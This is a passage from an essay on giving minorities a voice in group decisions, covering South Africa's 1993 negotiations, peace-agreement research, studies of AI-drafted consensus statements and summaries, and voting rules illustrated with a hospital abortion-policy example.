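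The Inkatha Freedom Party, whose support was mainly Zulu, wanted the parties to agree on a federal constitution before they set an election date. It walked out in June. In *The Withdrawal of the IFP from the Negotiating Council and Its Structures* (1993), the party complained that the chair had found sufficient consensus for the date with 15 in favor, eight against and three abstaining. According to the judges, Inkatha had lost its own motion by 15 to eight, and the date rested on a ruling from twelve days earlier. In both accounts, almost a third of the participants sided with Inkatha.

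Inkatha argued that consensus could not be sufficient if the government, the ANC's alliance or Inkatha was unable to accept the ruling. This would have protected Inkatha but not the smaller parties. Joe Slovo, the Communist leader allied with the ANC, took the opposite view when Inkatha made federalism a condition for negotiating. The Independent reported that he would not let anyone block the talks and said that "with or without them - we must proceed".

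The KwaZulu government, which Inkatha controlled, asked the court to overturn the rulings. The judges refused because the rules bound the parties only in honor. They said it was "at least debatable" whether the chairs had followed the rules, but did not decide the question.

The remaining parties approved an interim constitution that November. But an election without Inkatha risked a civil war in a region where political violence was already killing many people. Days before the April 1994 vote, Inkatha agreed to take part and the other signatories agreed to protect the Zulu monarchy in the constitution, according to the text in PeaceRep, a University of Edinburgh database. Inkatha won 10.5% of the vote and joined the new government.

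Slovo's approach kept the election on schedule, which may have saved lives. It also meant that Inkatha gained more from the danger its boycott posed than from its recorded objections. A small party that could not disrupt the election would have had only its recorded objections.

South Africa's 2024 coalition government replaced the chair's discretion with a fixed threshold. Under the terms in Politicsweb's *Decisions will be taken on principle of sufficient consensus*, coalition parties with 60% of the seats in parliament must agree, after every party has had a chance to speak. The ANC had 159 of the 400 seats and the Democratic Alliance had 87, or 61.5% together. The new rule is clearer, but it still gives each of these two parties a veto, because the coalition cannot reach 60% without both. The smaller parties have a right to object.

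### What exclusion costs and what it can buy

Statistics on peace agreements give reasons both to include more people and to limit who can block a deal. Desirée Nilsson found in 2012 that peace was 64% less likely to fail when an agreement included civil society groups, such as churches and human rights organizations. In 2018 Jana Krause and colleagues studied 82 agreements from 42 conflicts and found that peace lasted longer when women signed. Those agreements also contained more political reforms, and governments carried out more of them. The researchers attribute this to links between the women who signed and women's groups outside the talks.

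Selection may also explain part of this, since a government that lets churches or women's groups into the talks may already be more willing to reform. Few agreements had any women signatories, so a handful of unusual cases could affect the result.

Evidence on armed groups suggests the opposite. David Cunningham found in 2006 that civil wars lasted longer when more parties had the power to block a settlement. One reason is that each additional party can narrow the range of acceptable deals. In the wage dispute, the bargaining zone runs from 3.0% to 3.4%, but it shrinks by three-quarters if a second union must also agree and will not accept less than 3.3%. Another reason is that the last party to sign can demand extra concessions.

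An agreement that leaves out an armed group can still keep the peace among those who sign it. In a 2008 study of partial settlements, Nilsson found that the signatories were no more likely to return to war with each other when a rebel group stayed outside. They had apparently expected that group to keep fighting and had signed anyway. However, people who live near the excluded group may get no peace from the agreement.

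These findings are compatible because civil society groups usually bring information and public support to the talks but have no power to block them. An AI drafter makes it easy to hear from many such groups. But Inkatha's experience and the firemen's suggest that being heard can do a group little good if nobody has to respond. Exclusion is easier to defend when an agreement mostly binds the people who made it, as the one on Sinai did, than when negotiators bargain away something that belongs to the people left out, such as their jobs.

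### Minorities in the Habermas Machine

Each member's ranking counted equally in a Habermas Machine group. Tessler and colleagues separately measured whether the minority's views reached the text. Members disagreed at the start in 803 of the 1,047 rounds in the main experiments. On average, the minority made up 29% of the group.

The researchers used the scale from "no" to "yes" that they had also used to test for slant. They modeled each group statement's position as a mixture of the two sides' positions:

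$$s = (1-w)\,M + w\,m$$

Here $M$ and $m$ are the positions of the majority's and minority's opinions, and $w$ is the minority's weight. In the first statements, $w$ was 0.29, equal to the minority's share of the members. In the revised statements, it was 0.36. If the majority's opinions are at 0.8 and the minority's at 0.2, the first statement is at 0.63 and the revision at 0.58.

The critiques therefore served part of the purpose of the hearing that the Supreme Court wanted for the firemen. But the gain was small, and the scale does not measure whether a revision included the minority's most important reason.

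After the discussions, opinion nevertheless moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority. Arithmetic can explain part of this. A revision at 0.58 gives the minority extra weight but is still on the "yes" side of 0.5. If everyone moves partway toward it, someone at 0.45 may cross from "no" to "yes", but nobody can cross the other way, so the majority can grow despite the concession to the minority.

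That cannot be the whole explanation, because the minority grew in at least a fifth of the rounds. Persuasion and conformity may account for some of the rest.

### A thousand opinions in one summary

Results for larger groups are less favorable. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduced DeliberationBank, a collection of opinions and ratings for testing how well language models summarize public debates. For its study of minorities, 1,000 Americans wrote about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI had changed their lives. They also said whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. Eighteen language models then summarized all 1,000 opinions on each subject.

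A scoring program predicted how well each summary represented each person, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every model's summaries scored lower for people who considered themselves a minority. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, the best of the 18 models scored 0.07 higher than the worst in a broader test of summary quality.

The researchers also used a program to find opinions that were unusual for their side or topic, whatever their writers thought. Most models represented these opinions less well too, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. For random groups of the same size, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so chance does not explain the result.

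The scoring program is the weakest part of the study. Its developers trained it on ratings from thousands of people, but its scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with human ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose language model. People who called themselves a minority often also wrote that they were unsure, and the program may give a hesitant opinion a low score whatever the summary contains.

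Even if the scores are right, they do not contradict the Habermas Machine's results. Suppose that 71% of a group is at 1 on the scale and 29% is at 0. A proportional text would be at 0.71, which is 0.29 away from each member of the majority and 0.71 away from each member of the minority. The minority has its full share of influence, but the text represents each of its members much less well. If the minority's weight rises to 0.36, the text is 0.36 away from the majority and 0.64 away from the minority. The distances become equal only if the minority gets half the weight.

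The tasks also differed in group size and procedure. One dissenter supplies a fifth of the text the model reads in a group of five, but a thousandth in a group of 1,000. The Habermas Machine had a critique round, which the 18 models lacked. Those models' summaries stopped improving after about 100 opinions.

Tessler and colleagues propose dividing 1,000 people into groups of ten. A rare view would be visible at first, as one opinion in ten, but after the first merge it would be one in 100, and the system could still lose it. To keep it, an organizer would have to check each merge for missing views.

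### One group, three rules

The aggregation rule can decide whether a minority affects the result at all. Suppose 70 residents want the hospital to perform abortions and 30 do not. They consider three drafts:

- **F:** The hospital performs abortions and excuses staff who object.
- **G:** The hospital performs abortions only in the first twelve weeks, in a separate building with volunteer staff.
- **H:** The hospital performs abortions only in emergencies and pays for transport to an outside clinic.

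All 70 supporters rank the drafts F, G, H, and all 30 opponents rank them H, G, F. Everyone also rates each draft from 1 to 7 and says whether they approve of it.

| Draft | Average rating, supporters | Average rating, opponents | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 6.5 | 1.5 | 63 of 70 (90%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| G | 6.0 | 3.5 | 56 of 70 (80%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
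| H | 4.5 | 5.0 | 42 of 70 (60%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |

Each rule picks a different draft:

| Rule | F | G | H | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating of all 100 | 5.00 | 5.25 | 4.65 | G |
| Ranked choice (Schulze method) | Beats G and H by 70 to 30 | Beats H by 70 to 30 | Loses to both | F |
| Max-min agreement | 10% | 30% | 60% | H |

Under ranked choice, if the supporters stay united, F beats every other draft no matter how the 30 opponents vote. It would still win if supporters outnumbered opponents by only 51 to 49. In the Habermas Machine, a draft as one-sided as F might never reach the election, because the language model's task is to write every candidate as common ground.

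Averaging responds to the size of the minority. If $w$ is the opponents' share of the residents, the averages are

$$F = 6.5 - 5w, \qquad G = 6 - 2.5w, \qquad H = 4.5 + 0.5w$$

F wins when the opponents are less than 20% of the group, G wins when they are between 20% and 50%, and H wins when they are more than 50%. But averaging rewards people who exaggerate, as in the earlier example with three residents.

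Max-min agreement does not depend on group size. With three opponents and 97 supporters, and about the same approval rates in each group, H would still win. This rule makes sense when each group must ratify the text separately, as two countries must ratify a treaty, because F and G would then fail. It is harder to justify in a county, where three people would hold as much power as 97.

In this example the board can easily choose H, which has 63 approvals to F's 66 and could pass either a simple majority vote or separate votes in each group. Such a draft won't always exist, but a board can look for one by scoring the candidates under several rules. In their later paper, Tessler and colleagues call the aggregation rule a "transparent lever" and suggest that designers could set it to amplify minority voices. Designers could also set it to weaken those voices, so the board should choose the rule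 before it sees the drafts.

### Several statements instead of one

All three rules return a single text. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish and colleagues describe a method that returns several texts and guarantees every large enough group of like-minded people a fair share of them.

Suppose the hospital board wants five statements that describe the views of its 100 residents. Each statement will represent 20 people. The system works as follows:

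1. A language model looks for the statement that some 20 residents would all rate as highly as possible, judged by the lowest of their 20 ratings.
2. The system assigns the statement to those 20 and sets them aside.
3. It repeats both steps with the remaining residents until everyone has a statement.

If five statements each represent 20 people in a group of 70 supporters and 30 opponents, three might represent 60 supporters and one might represent 20 opponents. The remaining ten supporters and ten opponents would share the fifth, which may satisfy neither side. But the opponents would have at least one statement in their own terms, which ranked choice would not have given them.

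The guarantee covers any group $S$ with at least $n/k$ members, where $n$ is the number of people and $k$ is the number of statements. If $u_i$ is person $i$'s rating of a statement and $\omega_i$ is the statement assigned to that person, there is no such group, alternative statement $\alpha$ and rating $\theta$ for which

$$u_i(\alpha) \ge \theta > u_i(\omega_i) \quad \text{for every } i \text{ in } S$$

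In this example, if 20 residents each rate their assigned statement below, say, 5, then no missing statement would get at least 5 from all 20. A group of 19 has no such guarantee. If the board asked for only three statements, the threshold would rise to 34, so the 30 opponents would lose their guarantee.

The proof assumes that the language model always finds the best statement and predicts everyone's ratings correctly. Real models do neither, so a trial matters more than the proof. In Fish and colleagues' trial on abortion policy, 84 of 100 Americans felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented by the five statements.

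That is a very good result for describing opinion on such a divisive subject, but the five statements do not give the hospital the single policy it needs. They would be more useful at the beginning, to check that the drafter has understood every large group before it looks for a compromise.

### Who defines the groups?

Max-min agreement works only after someone has defined the groups. The organizers of the Israeli-Palestinian dialogue counted Palestinian citizens of Israel separately, which gave seven voters the power to block a statement. American railroad law instead treated all firemen as one group, which made the Black firemen a permanent minority before any bargaining began.

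In the hospital example, suppose that five of the 30 opponents reject abortion even in emergencies and approve none of the drafts. If the board counts them as a separate group, all three drafts score zero and the rule cannot choose between them. With enough small groups, max-min agreement amounts to requiring unanimity. If the board does not count them separately, H wins and the board cannot tell from its score that the five exist.

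Asking people whether they belong to a minority is not enough to identify who does. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* reports an overlap of less than 10% between the people who thought their views were unusual and the people whose views a program found unusual. One person who identified as a minority felt alone in using AI to talk about trauma, though many others had written about AI as a source of support. Another used AI to brew kombucha, which was rare, but did not feel like a minority.

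Fish and colleagues partly avoid the problem because their groups emerge from people's ratings, and the organizer chooses only the number of statements. That number still determines how large a group must be to matter, but choosing it is easier to defend in public than deciding which residents count as a community.

A board that uses max-min agreement could ask residents to propose ways of dividing themselves into groups before anyone sees a draft, and then publish the scores under each division. H might score well when the board divides residents by their view of abortion but badly when it divides them by car ownership. The board would then know that the transport clause needed work. A minimum group size would stop a few people from declaring themselves a group to get a veto.

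### Publishing the dissent

However the board divides residents into groups, some will lose. It could publish their objections beside the policy, as courts publish the opinions of judges who disagree. In the firemen's case, Justice Frank Murphy agreed with the result but wrote separately that the Court should have addressed the racism in the case as a constitutional issue. His opinion did not change the ruling, but later readers could see what the majority had avoided.

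Residents who took no part in the drafting would learn from a published dissent what they are being asked to accept, and they would be less likely to mistake a high approval score for unanimity. A dissent also gives the minority an alternative to voting against the text. An opponent of abortion might let draft H pass if the document also recorded that she considers the outside clinic wrong.

Dissenters should write their dissent themselves or at least approve it, because the language models in DeliberationBank were worst at representing people like them. Tessler and colleagues mention that AI could help participants write "dissenting notes" on each other's claims, and the system could then show those with broad support. This filter suits factual corrections, but it would remove most moral dissent, which by definition lacks broad support. Requiring a minimum number of signatures would work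 better. The board could use the threshold from generative social choice and print any dissent signed by at least 20 of the 100 residents.

Recording dissent has drawbacks. In a group of five, readers may be able to work out who wrote a dissent. People who have signed an objection may also find it harder to change their minds later. And a right to object can become a substitute for influence, as Inkatha found when it was allowed under the rules to record its disagreement and then asked not to obstruct the process.

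The board could reduce that last danger by promising to answer each dissent in writing and to reopen the policy after two years. By then both groups would know how many nurses had asked to be excused and how many women had needed the transport.
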